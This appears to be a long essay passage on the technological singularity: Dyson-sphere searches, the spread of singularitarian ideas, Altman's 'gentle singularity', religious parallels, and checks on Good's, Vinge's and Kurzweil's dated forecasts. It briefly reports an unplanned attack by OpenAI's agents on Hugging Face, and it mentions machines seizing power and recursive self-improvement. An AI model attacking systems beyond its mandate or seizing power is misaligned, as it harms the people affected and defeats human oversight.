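If other civilisations exist, some may have gone through a singularity long ago, and astronomers can look for the results. Bostrom was reasonably confident that a superintelligence would start a wave of colonisation spreading in all directions at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. Vinge had suggested that alien civilisations might be too weird for humans to interact with, which would explain why nobody has noticed any. He conceded in 1998 that the silence would be easier to explain if intelligent species tend to destroy themselves.

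The futurist John Smart expects successors to go in the opposite direction from Bostrom's. His "transcension hypothesis", which he summarised in Centauri Dreams' *the goodness of the universe* (2021), holds that advanced intelligence everywhere may inevitably turn towards "inner space". It would pack itself into ever smaller and denser forms and end in something like a black hole.

Bostrom's forecast is the easiest to test, because a civilisation that uses a lot of energy has to get rid of it as heat. In 1960 the physicist Freeman Dyson suggested looking for stars surrounded by energy collectors. Astronomers call such a structure a Dyson sphere, even if it is a swarm of separate satellites. Collectors near room temperature would glow in infrared light, at wavelengths around ten millionths of a metre, while blocking some of the star's visible light. A galaxy full of them would be unusually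 dim in visible light and unusually bright in infrared. This would be true however strange their owners were, so Vinge's weird aliens could stay hidden only if they used little energy or gave off heat that looked natural.

In *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies. II*, Wright, Griffith and colleagues (2014) used an infrared map of the whole sky from NASA's WISE satellite and reported that civilisations using the energy of an entire galaxy are very rare nearby. In *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies. III* (2015), the team examined about 100,000 sources and found no galaxy that gave off more than 85% of its starlight as waste heat. Fifty unusually bright sources still needed checking.

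Huang, Tao and Zhang (2026) studied the largest recent sample, 19,617 nearby galaxies, in *WISE/CatWISE Constraints on Dysonian Waste-Heat Technosignatures in Nearby Galaxies*. They treated all the infrared light from each galaxy as possible waste heat, which gives an upper limit on how much a civilisation there could be producing. They concluded that at most 0.016% of nearby galaxies could contain room-temperature collectors using 21% or more of the starlight of a galaxy like the Milky Way.

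That figure is less conclusive than it sounds. Huang and his co-authors obtained it by dividing 3 by the number of galaxies whose infrared light was faint enough to rule out such collectors, which must have been about 18,600. A galaxy that had them would be too bright to be counted, so the method could never have found one. It does rule out collectors in about 95% of the sample, galaxy by galaxy, which is useful. It doesn't rule them out in the other thousand or so galaxies, or in those the team had already removed because their colours suggested a burst of star formation or an active black hole. Dust probably explains nearly all of these, but the method can't distinguish dust from industry.

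In *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies. V*, Curtis, Rowland and colleagues (2026) studied only 129 galaxies but could have detected a civilisation in a single one. They measured each galaxy in up to 24 bands from ultraviolet to infrared and fitted a model of its stars, gas, dust and central black hole, with and without Dyson spheres. Ordinary dust and Dyson spheres both produce infrared light, but they affect the rest of the spectrum differently. The team tested the method on 1,419 cases made by adding artificial signals to the data. In old galaxies with little star formation, they could detect Dyson spheres that used as little as 4 to 5% of the starlight. In dusty spirals, the spheres had to use about 20% to be detected.

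Models with Dyson spheres did not fit any of the 129 galaxies better than models without them. If a fraction *f* of all galaxies had detectable swarms, the chance of finding none in a sample of *N* would be about e^(−*fN*), which drops to 5% when *fN* is 3. For 129 galaxies, that gives an upper limit on *f* of 2.3%. The published limit is 2.6% for swarms that use a quarter of the starlight, because the method would sometimes miss such a swarm.

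Curtis and colleagues also calculated when their method would reveal humanity to an astronomer in the Large Magellanic Cloud, a small neighbouring galaxy. Humans would first have to enclose the equivalent of every star within about 16 to 33 light years of the Sun. So far, they have put roughly a tenth of a square kilometre of solar panels into space.

Searches of individual stars can detect much smaller civilisations. In 2024 one such search, Project Hephaistos, led from Uppsala University, examined about five million stars within roughly a thousand light years and picked out seven candidates, all small red stars with too much infrared light. Korn, Suazo and colleagues (2026), in *Project Hephaistos*, found nothing unusual about the stars themselves and no sign that they were young enough to be surrounded by leftover dust. But the images from the WISE telescope are so blurred that a distant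 galaxy almost directly behind a star would look like part of it. Ren, Garrett and colleagues (2026), in *Archival Diagnostics for Potential Background Contaminants of Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere Candidates*, searched older images and radio surveys for such galaxies. Zackrisson, Bik and colleagues (2026), in *Project Hephaistos*, then examined two of the stars with the James Webb Space Telescope.

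| Candidate | Evidence of a background object from surveys | Sharper observations |
|---|---|---|
| A | Suggestive: a radio source nearby | – |
| B | Strong: a radio source in the same place | – |
| C | Strong: a faint neighbour in near-infrared images | – |
| D | None obvious | Webb found a galaxy behind the star |
| E | Marginal | Webb found a galaxy behind the star |
| F | Marginal | – |
| G | Strong: a radio source nearby | Radio telescopes found an active galaxy beside the star |

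Candidate D had shown no sign of contamination in any earlier survey, but Webb observations revealed a dusty galaxy about one arcsecond away that supplied nearly all the excess infrared light. The absence of visible contamination in older surveys is therefore weak evidence that any remaining candidate is artificial. Background galaxies probably account for the rest too, though nobody has yet confirmed this for A, B, C or F.

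Astronomers have so far confirmed no waste heat from any alien civilisation. This is evidence against the idea that civilisations are common and usually cover their galaxies with warm collectors. It doesn't refute Bostrom, who predicted what a superintelligence would do if one existed. There may be none within range, because life or intelligence is rare, or because civilisations die before building one.

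A very fast wave of colonisation would also be hard to see coming. If one set out at 90% of the speed of light from a galaxy 900 million light years away, the light from its departure would take 900 million years to reach Earth, and the colonists would arrive 100 million years later. People on Earth would see an untouched galaxy for the first nine-tenths of the colonists' journey. A silent sky is therefore better evidence against civilisations that settle their own galaxy and stop than against the fastest kind of expansion.

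Silence doesn't support Smart over Vinge either, since both expected it. But Smart also expects signs of life on a planet to stop when its civilisation turns inward. Civilisations nearer the centre of the galaxy should on average be older, so if he is right, astronomers should find fewer planets with signs of life there than further out. They can't test this yet, because Earth is the only planet known to have life.

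### Is there any point in steering?

Bostrom objected on practical grounds to the idea that people can know nothing about the world after the singularity. If that were true, he argued, they would have no reason to try to make the singularity go well, because they couldn't predict how their actions would affect the result. Funding research on safe machines would then make no more sense than funding research on dangerous ones.

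This is a difficulty for people who hold the strong claim and also call for caution, though it doesn't prove that the future is foreseeable. Caution makes sense only if some present choices make good outcomes more likely. Even a tiny difference would be enough, provided it was reliable. If one policy gave humans a 51% chance of survival and another 50%, people would have a very good reason to prefer the first, even if they knew almost nothing about the world the survivors would live in.

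Vinding (2022) argues in *Radical uncertainty about outcomes need not imply (similarly) radical uncertainty about strategies* that people can know much more about how to act than about what will happen, and compares the future with games such as chess. A beginner has no idea what the board will look like in twenty moves but still does well to protect the king. However, players learned such rules from centuries of games, and humanity may get only one singularity. Humanity would have to find its rules by reasoning, or from smaller upheavals that may not resemble a singularity.

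Preparation may also require less foresight than the argument about unforeseeability suggests. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) focus on the years when AI first speeds up research, and consider what would happen if a century of technological progress took a decade. People and institutions would not speed up as much. At ten times the pace, the thirteen-day Cuban missile crisis would have lasted about thirty-one hours.

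MacAskill and Moorhouse list the "grand challenges" they expect in that period. Machines might seize power, or a small group might use machines to seize it. New weapons might become available. Someone might permanently entrench their own values. Societies would have to decide how to treat digital minds and who owns resources in space. The list also includes unknown unknowns.

For problems that can wait, MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that people should concentrate on building a trustworthy superintelligence and let it deal with them. But some problems will arise before it exists, and some opportunities will have closed by then. A group that has already seized power, for example, may not let it advise anyone else. Early decisions also set precedents, and some preparations take a long time however good the advice is. The main treaty on outer space opened for signature in 1967, ten years after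 the first satellite. If technology were moving ten times as fast, a treaty that took ten years to agree would arrive after a century's worth of new technology.

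## How did the idea spread, and is it a religious hope in technical form?

### From an email list to institutes

In the 1990s the Extropians' email list was one of the few places where people discussed the singularity at length. Max More and Tom Bell had started the movement's magazine, *Extropy*, in 1988, and the list followed in 1991. Members also argued about digital money, life extension and freezing the dead. Bostrom, Hanson, Yudkowsky and Sandberg all wrote to the list, and some of them later founded organisations that spread the idea. Bostrom set up the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005, where Sandberg also worked.

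The Extropian Mark Plus coined the word "singularitarian" in 1991 for someone who believed in the concept of a singularity. Yudkowsky's *The Singularitarian Principles* narrowed the term in 2000 to people who thought the singularity was possible, involved nothing mystical and would benefit the world, and who worked to bring it about. Kurzweil loosened the definition in 2005 to cover anyone who understood the singularity and had reflected on what it meant for their own life. Someone who expected the singularity but dreaded it would therefore fit the 1991 and 2005 definitions, but not Yudkowsky's.

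Yudkowsky also co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000. He wanted to bring about superintelligence sooner, but within eight months he began to worry that a highly intelligent machine might not be benevolent. He turned to the question of how to make one "friendly", and the institute gradually became better known for its warnings.

The institute came to warn against building artificial general intelligence carelessly, but it also helped to recruit some of the people who worked on it. From 2006 it held a yearly Singularity Summit, beginning at Stanford University. Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, two founders of the AI company DeepMind, spoke at the 2010 summit. Through the summit they met Peter Thiel, a major donor to the institute, and he became one of their first investors. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky had got many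 people interested in artificial general intelligence and had helped DeepMind get funding.

Kurzweil and the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis founded Singularity University in 2008 and opened it the next year at NASA's Ames Research Center in California. It doesn't grant ordinary degrees, but offered entrepreneurs and executives courses on fast-improving technologies to prepare leaders for accelerating change. Someone could find these courses useful without expecting greater-than-human intelligence to emerge.

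The idea reached a large engineering audience in June 2008, when the magazine *IEEE Spectrum* devoted a special issue to it. The issue included Hanson's article on economics, an essay by Vinge on signs that a singularity was approaching, and one by the physicist Richard Jones doubting that nanotechnology would develop as its enthusiasts hoped. Gordon Moore, after whom Moore's law is named, said that the singularity would never happen. The science journalist John Horgan argued that neuroscientists were far from understanding the brain and called the singularity "a religious rather than a scientific vision".

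### Why many researchers dropped the word

Some of Vinge's earliest critics disliked the word "singularity". In the 1998 discussion, Peter McCluskey complained that its mathematical associations led people "with more apocalyptic tendencies" to expect a sudden jump, when the evidence suggested an S-curve. He proposed "the transcendence" instead. Vinge agreed that the greatest weakness of "singularity" was its suggestion that something becomes infinite. He liked "the transcendence", but noted that people might take it to mean a religious transformation.

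Bostrom gave the fullest explanation for abandoning the word "singularity" in *Superintelligence* (2014). He wrote that it had been used confusedly in many senses and had acquired "an unholy (yet almost millenarian) aura of techno-utopian connotations". Millenarians expect a perfect age to begin soon. Most of these meanings had nothing to do with his argument, so he thought he could be clearer without the word.

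The Singularity Institute changed its name for a more practical reason. It sold the Singularity Summit to Singularity University in December 2012 and became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute the following month. Luke Muehlhauser, its director at the time, said the two organisations wanted to avoid confusion between their names. He also retitled his online book, from *Facing the Singularity* to *Facing the Intelligence Explosion*.

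The newer terms are easier to argue about because researchers can study what they describe without deciding whether the future is foreseeable. "Superintelligence" refers to a kind of mind, and "intelligence explosion" to a process that might produce one. But neither term covers Vinge's claim that people's models of the world would fail, so researchers who adopted them had less occasion to discuss it.

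### Altman's gentle singularity

Company heads revived the word "singularity" while many researchers were avoiding it. Their main text is Altman's June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*. He begins by saying that humanity is "past the event horizon" and that "the takeoff has started", but he adds that life so far is "much less weird than it seems like it should be".

Altman expects progress to accelerate through three loops:

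- Researchers use AI to speed up AI research. He calls this "a larval version of recursive self-improvement", and says it isn't the same as a system rewriting its own code without help.
- AI earns money, which pays for more computers to run it.
- People build the first million humanoid robots in the old way. Those robots then dig up minerals, drive trucks and run factories, and so produce more robots, chip plants and data centres.

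Altman also argues that people will adapt. People who marvel that a machine can write a beautiful paragraph, he says, soon ask when it will write a novel. He imagines a subsistence farmer from a thousand years ago, who would think that many people today have "fake jobs" and are only playing games. The people doing those jobs take them seriously, and he expects their descendants to take seriously work that would look just as pointless today. He writes that in the 2030s people will still love their families and swim in lakes.

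Altman's gradual account is compatible with Vinge's, since Vinge allowed for a soft takeoff and hoped for one. Altman departs from him in two ways. Vinge's singularity requires a mind greater than any human one, and Altman writes only that humanity is "close to building" one. The larger difference is that Altman uses history to predict the future, while Vinge defined the singularity as the point where history stops being a guide. Altman predicts that people will find new things to do and to want "if history is any guide", and his example is how work changed after the industrial revolution.

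Altman finds it hard even to imagine what people will have discovered by 2035, and he doesn't know how far beyond human intelligence machines can go. But he is fairly confident about how people will live with the results. In Bostrom's terms, he accepts Superintelligence and much of Verticality but drops most of Unpredictability.

As evidence that people will adapt, he points out that they quickly got used to the AI of the early 2020s. But those systems were tools that worked for people who could switch them off, so getting used to them is weak evidence about how people would adapt to living beside minds that don't need users.

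Altman also writes that progress "always looks vertical looking forward and flat going backwards", though it is one smooth curve. Kelly used the same fact about exponentials in 2006 to argue that the singularity was meaningless. If the curve looks the same from every point, it can't show that anybody has just passed an event horizon.

The image of a horizon suits a singularity that begins gently. The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* reports Bostrom's remark that a person falling into a black hole could glide over the horizon while everything seemed the same as before. But that person can never get back out and is on the way to the centre. Altman's use of the image includes the uneventful crossing but leaves out what follows.

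Altman says people must first solve the alignment problem, which means making AI systems reliably pursue what people want over the long term, and then make superintelligence cheap and widely available. His essay gives no reason to expect a gentle outcome if they fail to solve alignment. In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complained that Altman was trying to convince readers that everything would be fine when, by default, it wouldn't be. *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public*, in the newsletter Faster, Please!, also describes the essay as an attempt to persuade, starting with a title that makes superintelligence sound manageable.

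### The word in 2026

By July 2026 Altman had gone further, telling a podcast that "we are now, like, in the singularity", according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*. He was one of several technology leaders to use the word that year. The dates and claims below come mainly from Kahn (2026), *Welcome to the singularity*, and Albergotti (2026), *DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis on what Google AI products say about ‘singularity’*.

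| Speaker | Date in 2026 | Claim | What the speaker had in mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk | January, July | "We are in the Singularity" | In July, recent AI advances, including an attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI platform Hugging Face |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | May, June | Humanity is in "the foothills of the singularity" | "The era that we're in" |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | July | "We are now, like, in the singularity" | The approach of superintelligent AI |
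| Patrick and John Collison, Stripe | August | The world entered the singularity on 1 January | A surge in new businesses |
| Jack Clark, Anthropic | October | The singularity began this year | AI speeding up science until people struggle to keep up |

Clark credited his definition to Vinge, but a pace that people can't match is closer to Kurzweil's meaning. Clark (2026) had already published a story in *Import AI 458* in May about what a good singularity might look like. Hassabis was the most cautious of the five. According to the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026), he told an audience at Stanford in June that in ten years people would realise they had been standing in the foothills, which places the singularity itself in the future.

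The Collisons, who run the payments company Stripe, admit in their letter to investors that the term is "fuzzy and perhaps overworked", but their evidence is unusually concrete. The number of companies formed through Stripe's incorporation service more than doubled, and new sign-ups to Stripe rose by 50% in a year. Kahn adds an analysis of American census data in which one-person firms increased by 20% while larger new firms barely increased. But an economist could explain this in the usual way, because if software lets one person do the work of several, starting a business becomes cheaper and more people do it. A change that familiar models can still explain isn't yet a singularity in Vinge's sense.

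The AI researcher Gary Marcus objected that, as far as he knew, none of the company heads had defined the word. In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, he goes through several possible definitions and finds that none fits the present. Hassabis had defined it in May as "the era that we're in", but that is always true. A claim that nobody can refute is convenient for companies whose value depends on what investors expect of AI.

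The critics don't agree on a meaning either. Riemer and Peter (2026), in *Sam Altman says we’re ‘in the singularity’ with AI*, say that Vinge gave the term a precise definition, in which machine intelligence exceeds human intelligence and keeps improving itself. They object that a trained AI model can't change its own internal settings while it runs. This is a fair objection to the idea of a machine that rewrites itself, but Good needed only a machine that could design a better successor, and Vinge also counted enhanced humans. The technology analyst Brian Jackson added a further requirement, telling Quiroz-Gutierrez that AI would have to set its own goals and sustain itself. Shivam, in *AI singularity explained*, aptly calls Altman's podcast remark a claim about a word. The record of dated predictions can help answer the separate question of whether progress has been fast enough to justify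 the excitement.

### The Rapture for nerds

Sandberg had compared appeals to the unknowable singularity with appeals to the will of God, and others in the 1998 discussion saw a wider resemblance to religion. The novelist and physicist David Brin placed Vinge's idea in a long tradition of hopes for human transcendence. For most of history, he wrote, people sought a higher state through prayer, moral behaviour or mental discipline. In the last century, some had also sought it through knowledge and skill, an approach he called "techno-transcendentalism".

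Brin's examples included Marxism, Freudian psychology, eugenics, space colonies and the 1950s promise of nuclear energy "too cheap to meter". He thought these dreams often came with contempt for ordinary society and a belief in some kind of salvation outside it. Altman closes his essay with a promise similar to the nuclear one, "intelligence too cheap to meter".

Brin nevertheless thought a singularity very likely, because "the alternative is simply too awful to accept". He argued that weapons of mass destruction were spreading so fast that only a rapid growth in wisdom could save people from them. This explains why someone would want a singularity, but gives no reason to expect one. Max More was more wary, writing that the idea combined technological excitement with "the essence of Christian apocalyptic and millenarian hopes", and that anything so attractive deserved critical examination.

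The best-known version of the comparison, "the Rapture for nerds", appeared in the same year. The *Encyclopedia of Science Fiction* traces it to a character in Ken MacLeod's novel *The Cassini Division* (1998). Some Protestants believe that in the Rapture, Christ will take the faithful up to heaven and leave everybody else behind. Horgan repeated the phrase in 2008 as MacLeod's own view, and urged engineers to work on poverty, disease and climate change instead of indulging in "escapist, pseudoscientific fantasies".

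In *Apocalyptic AI* (2010), Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, argued in detail that popular books on robotics and AI by Moravec, Kurzweil and others follow the pattern of ancient Jewish and Christian apocalypses. The ancient writers felt alienated from the world and looked forward to a new one, which people would enter in purified bodies. In Geraci's modern examples, the source of alienation is the human body, with its short life and slow brain, and the new world is largely virtual. He also thought such promises helped researchers win prestige and funding.

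In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres argue that seven movements share members and a descent from twentieth-century eugenics. "TESCREAL" stands for these movements: transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Gebru and Torres also argue that the hope of reaching utopia through artificial general intelligence leads companies to build systems with such broad purposes that nobody can properly test them for safety.

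The history of the Extropians' list supports the claim about shared members. But the bundle also includes some of the companies' fiercest opponents. Yudkowsky now wants governments to stop the development of superintelligence, so no one can tell from a person's membership in one of these movements whether they support building it. The complaint about testing is the strongest part of the argument, and it doesn't depend on the link to eugenics.

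### Four features of apocalyptic belief

Writers who compare the singularity to a religious hope usually point to some of these four features: the event is imminent, breaks history in two, gives people new bodies, and saves a chosen group. Geraci found his pattern mainly in Moravec and Kurzweil, so whether it also fits Vinge is a separate question.

In 1993 Vinge expected the singularity within thirty years, and Kurzweil, who was born in 1948, expects it in 2045, when he would be 97. Sceptics have long suspected that forecasters choose dates they can hope to live to see. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala tested this in 2012 on 95 dated predictions of human-level AI and found no sign that the dates depended on the forecasters' life expectancy. However, more than a third of the predictions were for 15 to 25 years after they were made. A prediction in that range is near enough to interest readers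 but will not soon be proved wrong.

The idea of a break in history fits Vinge better than Kurzweil. Vinge wrote that the human era would end, perhaps within days. Kurzweil calls the singularity a rupture, but he insists that the curve has no discontinuity, and his six epochs lead steadily up to it. Scholars of religion also recognise this gradual form of hope. Catherine Wessinger distinguishes catastrophic millennialism, in which the old world must be destroyed first, from progressive millennialism, in which people gradually improve the world until the perfect age arrives. Kurzweil and Altman are much closer to the progressive kind. Vinge doesn't fit either kind well, since he never promised that the next age would be good.

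Chislenko offered a less religious explanation for the feeling that a break in history is near. He remembered people extrapolating population growth, then energy use, then expansion into space, and finally computing power. Each time, all of history seemed to have been leading up to whichever quantity was then growing fastest. He and his son once calculated when the boy would be as big as a giraffe if he kept doubling in height every five years.

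New bodies are central to Kurzweil's vision. He wants machines in the bloodstream to prevent ageing, and he has built a chatbot from his dead father's writings in the hope of eventually recreating more of him, which is close to a hope of resurrection. He still presents the merger with machines as natural for humans, and in Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026) he calls it "expanding who we are". Vinge was drawn to the same possibilities but promised much less, because he thought anyone who lived for a million years would have to become something much greater on the way.

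The idea of a chosen group is the weakest match between the singularity and apocalyptic belief. In apocalyptic belief, faith or conduct decides who is saved. Vinge's worst outcomes would kill believers and sceptics alike, and he worried that enhancing individuals would produce a sinister elite. His novel *Marooned in Realtime* closely resembles the Rapture, but its characters are left behind only because they were inside bobbles (stasis fields) at the time.

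Kurzweil expects falling prices to make enhancement available to nearly everyone, and machines to look after those who refuse it. In his view, people can benefit from the singularity without believing in it, provided they live long enough, which is one reason he has taken such care of his health. His version of the singularity also comes closest to including a god. In a conversation with Bill Gates that he published in 2005, he said that God did not exist yet but would once intelligence had spread through the universe and woken it up.

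Kurzweil therefore matches the pattern well on imminence and new bodies, only partly on the break, and poorly on the chosen group. Vinge matches it on the first two features in the list and hardly at all on the others. Unlike most apocalypses, his account also offers no assurance that good will win.

### Does it matter where a belief comes from?

Even a perfect match wouldn't show that the forecast was false. H. G. Wells imagined atomic bombs in his novel *The World Set Free* (1914), in which a terrible war leads to a peaceful world government, an apocalypse followed by a new age. The physicist Leo Szilard read the book in 1932 and thought of the nuclear chain reaction the following year. The physics worked and the bombs were soon built, but the world government never came. People had to judge the physical claim and the hope of redemption on separate evidence, even though both appeared in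 the same book.

The origins of a belief matter to anyone who relies on other people's confidence in it. If Kurzweil would have believed in the singularity whatever the data showed, his belief is not additional evidence for it. The same applies to a chief executive who would profit from it. In both cases, the solution is to judge the arguments without relying on the speaker's confidence.

Kurzweil answers the charge that his predictions are religious by saying that they come from measurements. But he measured computing power, and the claims that sound most religious are about defeating death and waking the universe.

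Vinge told Brin that he had probably taken up the subject in the hope that logic and technology would lead to conclusions that met "some kind of inner needs". He thought that any thinker who denied such a bias was at least self-deceiving. Yudkowsky had just argued that the singularity was both good and nearly inevitable. Vinge felt "great emotional resonance" with this, and took the feeling as a reason to be very careful. He noticed that many of the most successful ideologies had combined the same two claims, whether or not they were true.

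He added that the combination is sometimes true, and that people should compare events with the scenarios they had imagined. He suggested signs that anyone could check, whatever they hoped for. One was the mass unemployment he had predicted in 1993. Another was that the most effective research organisations would no longer run short of scientists and engineers.

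## Have the dated predictions come true?

Vinge's advice to compare events with forecasts is easiest to follow when the forecaster gave a date. Good, Vinge and Kurzweil all did.

| Forecaster | Prediction | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Good, 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine is "more probable than not" within the twentieth century | Did not happen |
| Vinge, 1993 | Superhuman intelligence within thirty years | Did not happen by 2023 |
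| Vinge, 1993 | He would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030 | Right about 2005, undecided about 2030 |
| Kurzweil, 2005 and 2024 | AI matches human intelligence by 2029 | Undecided |
| Kurzweil, 2005 and 2024 | The singularity comes in 2045 | Undecided |

Good's prediction did not come close to being fulfilled. By the end of the century, Deep Blue had beaten the world chess champion, but it could only play chess, whereas Good's machine had to far surpass people at every intellectual activity. Good had only said that the machine was more likely than not, however, so its absence doesn't by itself show that his estimate was unreasonable.

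Vinge stated his thirty-year forecast in two ways. He wrote that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence by 2023, and a defender could argue that they did, since nobody knows exactly what the means are. He also wrote that superhuman intelligence would actually be created in that time, which was wrong. He added the dates 2005 and 2030 because the journalist Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had already spent thirty years promising results within thirty years.

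Vinge wrote "surprised" rather than giving a probability, but the passing years count against his prediction even before 2030. Suppose he had given a 90% chance to the 26 years from 2005 to 2030, spread evenly, and 10% to later dates. With four years left and no other evidence, the chance of meeting the deadline would have fallen to about 58%. Recent progress in AI is a reason to raise that estimate.

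Kurzweil's date of 2029 has an unusually exact test, because in 2002 he bet the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor $20,000 that a machine would pass the Turing test by then, with judges questioning each candidate for two hours. Machines already do well in shorter tests. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported in 2025 that people who chatted for five minutes with a person and with the AI model GPT-4.5 took the model for the human 73% of the time when it was instructed to play a particular character. A two-hour test gives judges far more chances to identify the machine. Even a machine that passed might be unable to do much of the work people do.

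### Kurzweil's marks

In 2010, Kurzweil graded 147 predictions he had made for 2009. He counted 115 as entirely correct, 12 as essentially correct, 17 as partially correct and 3 as wrong, and so claimed an accuracy of 86%. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, gave the 2009 predictions in Kurzweil's 1999 book to volunteers, who judged roughly half of them right and half wrong. When Armstrong did the same for the book's predictions about 2019, the volunteers judged about half of them plainly false and about a quarter true or nearly true.

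Much of the gap comes from vague wording, which lets a sympathetic grader count a device as "common" when only a few people own one. Getting half right is respectable for technology forecasts ten years ahead, but it is much less than 86%. The forecasts were also less accurate the further ahead they were, which is a reason to trust the 2029 prediction more than the one for 2045.

Kurzweil also made economic predictions in 2005, including that by 2040 the debts people then worried about would "seem like a molehill" beside the new wealth. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Kurzweilomics Revisited* quotes this claim and points out that more than half of that time has passed. Exponential growth brings most of its gains late, but if wealth were on course to grow a hundredfold by 2040, it would have grown tenfold by the halfway point. American output has grown by about half in twenty years.

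### The signs Vinge told people to watch for

Vinge (2005), in *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005*, recommended imagining several scenarios rather than relying on one, then watching for symptoms of each, though he admitted that this would not cover every surprise.

One symptom was the automation of increasingly high-level jobs. In 1993 he thought truly productive work already belonged to "a steadily smaller and more elite fraction of humanity". Programming is the clearest recent case. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's staff wrote their own code until 2023, then used chatbots for short snippets, and from 2025 used agents that write and edit whole files. By Anthropic's own count, its AI system Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026.

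The matching symptom, mass unemployment, has not appeared. Vinge meant lasting unemployment caused by technology, and he specifically excluded jobs moving to new sectors. The best-known evidence concerns young workers. A study by the economist Erik Brynjolfsson, described in Fortune (2026), found that AI was disproportionately hitting those aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to it. An August 2026 update by Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen put employment in that group 19% below that of its peers, but its title begins "No Widespread Displacement". The gap may be the start of what Vinge predicted, unless those young people have found other work.

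Of Vinge's signs, the shift from deterministic engineering methods to less predictable, biological ones has held up best. He allowed ten or fifteen years for it, which put the deadline between 2008 and 2013. In 2012 a neural network won a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin, and such networks soon became the standard method in the field. Engineers train them on examples instead of writing rules, and often can't explain why a network gave a particular answer.

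He even expected people to accept this unpredictability where lives were at stake, because they had long relied on animals. Driverless cars now use neural networks to recognise pedestrians. But the old methods haven't disappeared, though he had imagined they might, and much of what the new systems produce is ordinary deterministic code. The sign also shows only that engineers found a way past one obstacle, and they may meet others.

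Surprise among the researchers is a less useful sign, because Vinge expected it at the moment of the singularity, too late to serve as a warning. OpenAI did not plan its agents' attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, for example, but engineers have always built things that behaved unexpectedly, so smaller surprises like this can't show how close a singularity is.

He also expected the best research organisations to stop running short of scientists and engineers. This had clearly not happened by June 2025, when Altman said that Meta had offered members of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Vinge also wrote that the singularity would loom larger "until the notion becomes a commonplace". The company heads who announced it in 2026 made this prediction come true, whether or not their announcements were correct.

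### The signs of failure

In 1993 Vinge also expected that, if he was wrong, hardware performance would level off in the early 2000s, but it kept improving. The economist William Nordhaus calculated that the cost of a standard computation fell by an average of 53% a year from 1940 to 2014. Individual chips may have improved more slowly towards the end of that period, but engineers made up for this by running many of them in parallel.

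Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law, under which software improves only with the logarithm of hardware power, is harder to judge because Vinge never said how to measure software's effectiveness. In chess, the result depends on the measure. Suppose each doubling of computing power adds 50 points to a program's rating. The rating then rises with the logarithm of hardware power, as the Counterpoint requires. But eight doublings add 400 points, and every 400 points multiplies the ratio of the program's expected score to a fixed opponent's by ten. If computing power doubles at regular intervals, the rating rises linearly while the ratio grows exponentially.

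Recent AI progress looks exponential on a measure used by METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems. A model's "time horizon" is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. The horizon was about three and a half minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos three years later. It therefore doubled more than eight times, on average at least once every four and a half months.

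METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so its chart can no longer show whether the trend is continuing. The tasks are mostly in software and have results that are easy to score. A model that succeeds half the time also needs somebody to check its work, and checking a two-day task may take hours. Still, the trend is hard to reconcile with the Counterpoint, under which better hardware would have produced ever smaller relative gains.

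In *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, Vinge (2007) imagined a future in which nobody works out how to write the software for a mind. Projects to exploit increasingly powerful hardware fail so badly that no amount of money can disguise it. For example, he suggested that a bug in a fully automatic air traffic system could bring a dozen aircraft to the same point in space. Customers stop wanting better chips because nobody can use them, manufacturers slow down, and Moore's law fails even though physics would allow it to continue. In 2040, elderly nerds in care homes are asking where the singularity is. People have superb entertainment and vast databases they can't properly exploit, and they call the period the "Age of Failed Dreams".

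Demand for hardware has so far risen rather than collapsed. According to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity*, information-processing equipment's share of American business equipment has recovered to a level last seen in the early 2000s. Demand could still collapse if customers find that the new systems aren't worth their cost.

In the 2007 talk, Vinge also said he thought that plans reaching past fifty years could be very important if no singularity occurred, whereas a singularity would make it impractical to think more than a few decades ahead. He sketched three futures without one: a return to nuclear confrontation, a long golden age with a smaller and richer population, and a "Wheel of Time" in which civilisation repeatedly falls and recovers. He found the wheel much more plausible than the golden age, and recommended self-sufficient settlements in space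 so that a single disaster could not wipe out humanity.

### Is AI speeding up AI research?

Good's runaway requires machines to improve their successors, so the most direct evidence would come from inside the companies that build them. In September 2026 Anthropic said that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to produce the ratings. The percentage also doesn't measure how fast research is moving, since the slowest remaining part can hold up the whole project.

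Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, modelled what a self-sustaining acceleration would need. They express each link in a feedback loop as an elasticity, the percentage by which one thing changes when another rises by 1%, and multiply the elasticities together. Suppose a 1% better model speeds up research by 0.8%, and 1% faster research makes the next model 0.5% better. The product is 0.4, so a 1% improvement leads to a further 0.4%, then 0.16%, and so on, and the total never reaches 1.7%. If the product were 1.1, each round would add more than the last.

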